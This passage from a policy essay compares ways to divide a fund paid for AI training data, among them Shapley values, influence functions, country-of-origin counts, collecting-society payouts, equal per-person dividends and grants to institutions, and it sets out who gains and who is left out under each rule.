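
### Paying for measured contribution

The most intuitive way to divide a pool is to pay people according to how much their work improved the model. A developer could measure this by training the model with and without each source, but this method fails when sources overlap. Suppose a model earns 60 for its programming skills, which it could learn from either of two similar forums, and 40 for its medical knowledge, which it can learn only from one archive. Removing one forum would not reduce the model's earnings, because the other teaches the same skills. Neither forum would therefore be paid, although removing both forums would reduce earnings by 60.

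The Shapley value, which India's committee considered for its licence, deals with this overlap. It imagines the contributors joining one at a time:

Shapley value = average over all orders of (value after the contributor joins − value before)

Each forum adds 60 in the half of the orders where it comes before its rival and nothing in the other half, so its share is the average, 30. The archive always adds 40, so its share is 40. The three shares add up to 100, which equals the model's earnings.

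Dividing money by Shapley values is fair to overlapping sources, but owners can exploit it by copying their own material. Suppose two interchangeable forums split 60 equally. If one copies itself to a second website, each of the three sources receives 20, so the owner of the copied forum collects 40 instead of 30. Anyone using this method would need to detect copies reliably, including paraphrases written by AI.

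Calculating exact Shapley values is also impossible at scale, because it requires training and evaluating a separate model for every combination of sources, and thirty sources have more than a billion combinations. In 2024 Jiachen Wang and colleagues showed how to estimate the values during a single training run, but they tested this on models with at most a few hundred million parameters, far smaller than a frontier model.

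Influence functions offer a different shortcut. They estimate how an answer would change if a passage counted slightly more in training:

influence ≈ g(answer) × H⁻¹ × g(passage)

Here g(passage) is the direction in which training on the passage moves the model's parameters, and g(answer) is the direction that would make the answer more likely. The score is high when the two directions are similar. H is a matrix that describes how hard it is to move the parameters in each direction. Researchers approximate H because the full matrix for a model with a billion parameters would have a billion rows and a billion columns, which makes it the hard part to compute.

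In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used influence functions to estimate which training passages shaped the answers of models with up to 52 billion parameters. Some passages mattered far more than others, but the answers they studied generally drew on many passages. Zhe Li and colleagues (2024) tested the method's accuracy by fine-tuning language models on data whose effects they knew, and found that it often failed to identify the examples responsible.

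Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google raised a different problem in the same year, using a model with 8 billion parameters. Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while their influence method was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to give that fact as an answer. The two sets of passages often differed, so if payments followed influence, a reporter who broke a story might earn less than someone whose unrelated page made the model more likely to answer correctly. The gap narrowed for larger models trained on more text, so this may be less of a problem in the models people now use.

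Even with better measurement, a single page would earn very little. If a developer divided the $1.18 billion by length across a training set of 10 trillion tokens, a 1,000-word article would earn about 15 cents a year and a writer's ten novels about $150. The same writer would receive more than $15,000 from the *Bartz* settlement for ten eligible novels, after her publisher took half. The *Bartz* total was only slightly larger, but it was divided among 450,000 books rather than across the whole web.

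That 15 cents is an average. The article's marginal value is lower because other pages contain most of the same information. Random choices in training also make a model come out slightly different when it is trained twice on the same data, and the effect of removing one article would be too small to distinguish from that variation.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as an improvement. Ten hours of isiXhosa speech hardly affect a model's average score across all languages, but can noticeably improve its score in isiXhosa. If improvement is measured by revenue, speakers of small languages earn almost nothing because few paying customers use those languages.

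Jia and colleagues suggest valuing whole datasets before a sale instead of single pages after training. A buyer would train a small model on a sample, then estimate how much the full dataset would help a large one. Small contributors whose data suited the same task could sell it together. This could work for new recordings or specialist archives, though Jia and colleagues list it as an open question whether such estimates hold for other kinds of data and models. The method helps little with text that developers have already copied. Records of who made that text are also poor. An audit of more than 1,800 datasets, cited in the paper, found that over 70% lacked licence information.

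### Counting where data comes from

A fund could count how much data came from each country instead of measuring individual works. Governments have considered this for the Cali Fund, and Makowska-Curran simulated the results for 191 countries. Her figures cover only the half of the fund that would go to countries, not the half for Indigenous peoples and local communities. "Rich Western countries" in the table means the UN's regional group of Western Europe, Canada, Australia and a few others, but not the United States.

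| Basis for dividing the money | Rich Western countries | Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of published sequences | 47.8% | 6.4% |
| Need for scientific capacity | 2.5% | 41.2% |
| Origin, need and biodiversity equally | 9.5% | 31.6% |

Paying countries by the origin of the data would return money to the places that supplied it, but would favor those with the most sequencing machines, because public databases hold the most sequences from them. Makowska-Curran argues that sequence counts therefore measure research capacity more than biodiversity. Canada would gain $131 million a year if shares depended on origin alone, compared with about $2 million under equal weights, though her data on what Canadian companies would pay in are incomplete.

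Choices that seem technical matter almost as much. When she replaced the raw counts with their logarithms, so that a country with a thousand times as many sequences no longer received a thousand times as much money, the Western share under the origin rule fell from 47.8% to 16%. Multiplying a country's scores for origin, need and biodiversity instead of adding them can also shift money away from rich countries, because a near-zero score for need then makes the whole total small. With one way of scaling the scores, this cut the Western share from 21.3% to 8%, even though the three criteria kept equal weights.

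Paying for training data would probably produce the same bias. More than 40% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, which is the first language of only about one person in 20. A rule that paid by volume of text would reward countries that have had cheap internet access for decades. It would pay Māori little, partly because colonial schools suppressed their language.

### Paying by sales or use

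For more than a century, collecting societies have divided money without measuring contribution. A radio station reports which songs it played, and the society pays the songwriters in proportion. When nobody can observe the use, as with private copying at home, societies rely on substitutes such as sales, broadcasts and surveys. In June 2026 the Dutch Council for Culture recommended a levy on generative AI, with the money to go to creators and the cultural sector through these societies (Gore-Langton, 2026, *AI firms should pay artists for their work, culture advisers say*).

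VG Wort, the German society for writers, already pays writers for web articles if a text is long enough and a hidden counter on the page records enough visits in a year. A similar rule could include many bloggers and freelance journalists whom a publisher's licence would not cover.

However, page visits are a bad measure of what AI companies owe a writer. If AI answers kept readers away from her article, it would get fewer visits, and her payment would fall as the harm grew. Records of which pages a chatbot fetched would be a better measure for live answers, but they don't show which pages were used in training.

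Dividing the money by sales records would also favor authors who already sell well, though a bestseller may contribute no more to a model's training than an obscure book of the same length. Britain limits this effect in its scheme for library loans. The government pays authors a little over ten pence per loan, with loans estimated from a sample of libraries, but no author can receive more than £6,600 a year. An AI fund could use a similar cap to spread the money among more working writers.

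Collecting societies must also decide how much publishers get. In 2016 Germany's highest civil court ruled that one such society, VG Wort, had no right to give publishers a fixed share of money the law owed to authors. Parliament later allowed publishers to take part again, but guaranteed authors at least two-thirds. This kind of guarantee addresses much of Izyumenko's concern, since it applies regardless of what an author has signed. But it doesn't help people who never join a collecting society, such as someone who posted many helpful comments under a nickname.

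### An equal share for everyone

Alaska's dividend avoids questions about contribution by paying every eligible resident the same amount. The equivalent for training data would be an equal payment to everyone who uses the internet, on the grounds that models learn from a shared culture and nobody can separate one person's part in it.

About 6 billion people were online in 2025, according to the UN's telecommunications agency:

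$1.18 billion ÷ 6 billion people ≈ 20 cents each

Sending someone 20 cents would often cost more than 20 cents. Even the highest charge considered for the two companies, 7% of worldwide revenue, would provide only $1.38 per person. Paying each person $1,200, the amount of Alaska's 2026 dividend, would take $7.2 trillion a year, about 60 times the two companies' combined revenue. Alaska can pay that much because some 600,000 people share a fund built up over five decades.

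Dividing the money among fewer people would raise each payment somewhat. If Europe raised the same $1.18 billion and divided it among the EU's 450 million residents, each would get about $2.60. But a European dividend would leave out the people in poorer countries who are central to the complaint about extractivism. A worldwide dividend would send most of the money to Asia, Africa and Latin America, where most internet users live. It is the only one of these rules that would do so without anyone judging need.

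Equal payment is also a weak response to the losses AI causes. An illustrator who has lost half her clients would receive the same 20 cents as someone who has never posted anything. A rule based on internet use would exclude the more than 2 billion people who are offline, including elders whose songs and stories other people put online.

### Paying institutions

A twenty-cent payment is almost useless to one person, but the full $1.18 billion is roughly six times what the Wikimedia Foundation spends in a year. A fund could pool the money and give it to institutions that maintain shared knowledge, such as Wikipedia, research repositories, public archives, open-source projects and community language centres. The Plant Treaty's fund works this way, supporting farmers' projects regardless of whose seeds generated the money.

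Collective funding would address several of the harms better than payments to individuals would. It could cover the cost of serving crawlers, pay staff to help volunteers deal with AI-written submissions, and support recordings in languages that commercial developers neglect. Volunteers who would refuse a few dollars for their edits may still welcome reliable servers. However, grants would not bring back the questions that Stack Overflow has lost.

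Choosing the institutions would be difficult. A forum run by two people in their spare time lacks the staff that large organisations have to write applications. A government that controlled the fund could favour museums it liked over archives that embarrassed it. Wikipedia could also become dependent on the companies whose products take away its readers, and small donors might stop giving if they thought those companies were paying. An independent board, multi-year grants and a limit on how much of an institution's budget can come from the fund would reduce these risks.

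Communities with shared heritage would need authority over how the money is spent, which they would not have if outside officials chose which language projects to support. The Cali Fund's rules let Indigenous peoples and local communities decide what they need, and an AI fund could reserve part of its money for these communities on the same terms.

### Who gains and who is left out

Each rule serves some of the four groups of contributors (professional creators, volunteers, platform users and communities with shared heritage) and largely misses others.

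| Rule | Who gains most | Who gets little or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Measured contribution | Owners of large or unusual archives | Platform users and volunteers, whose separate posts add almost nothing, and speakers of languages with few paying customers |
| Sales or use | Successful professional creators and their publishers | Volunteers, platform users and communities whose heritage has no registered author |
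| Equal payment per person | People who contributed little, and populous poorer countries as a whole | Professional creators who lost income, and community members who are offline |
| Grants to institutions | Volunteer projects, archives and language centres | Professional creators and most platform users |

A fund could combine rules, for example by paying professional creators through collecting societies and giving the rest to shared projects and communities. The split would be a political choice, because there is no objective way to measure the value of novelists' royalties against that of a Māori language centre.

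Platform users are the hardest group to pay. Reddit had about 73 million daily users when it disclosed licences worth $203 million. Sharing the entire sum equally among them would have given each less than $3. Sharing it among the roughly 60,000 volunteer moderators active on a typical day would have given each about $3,400. Paying only the moderators would reward people whose regular work keeps the site usable, but the users who wrote most of the posts would get nothing.
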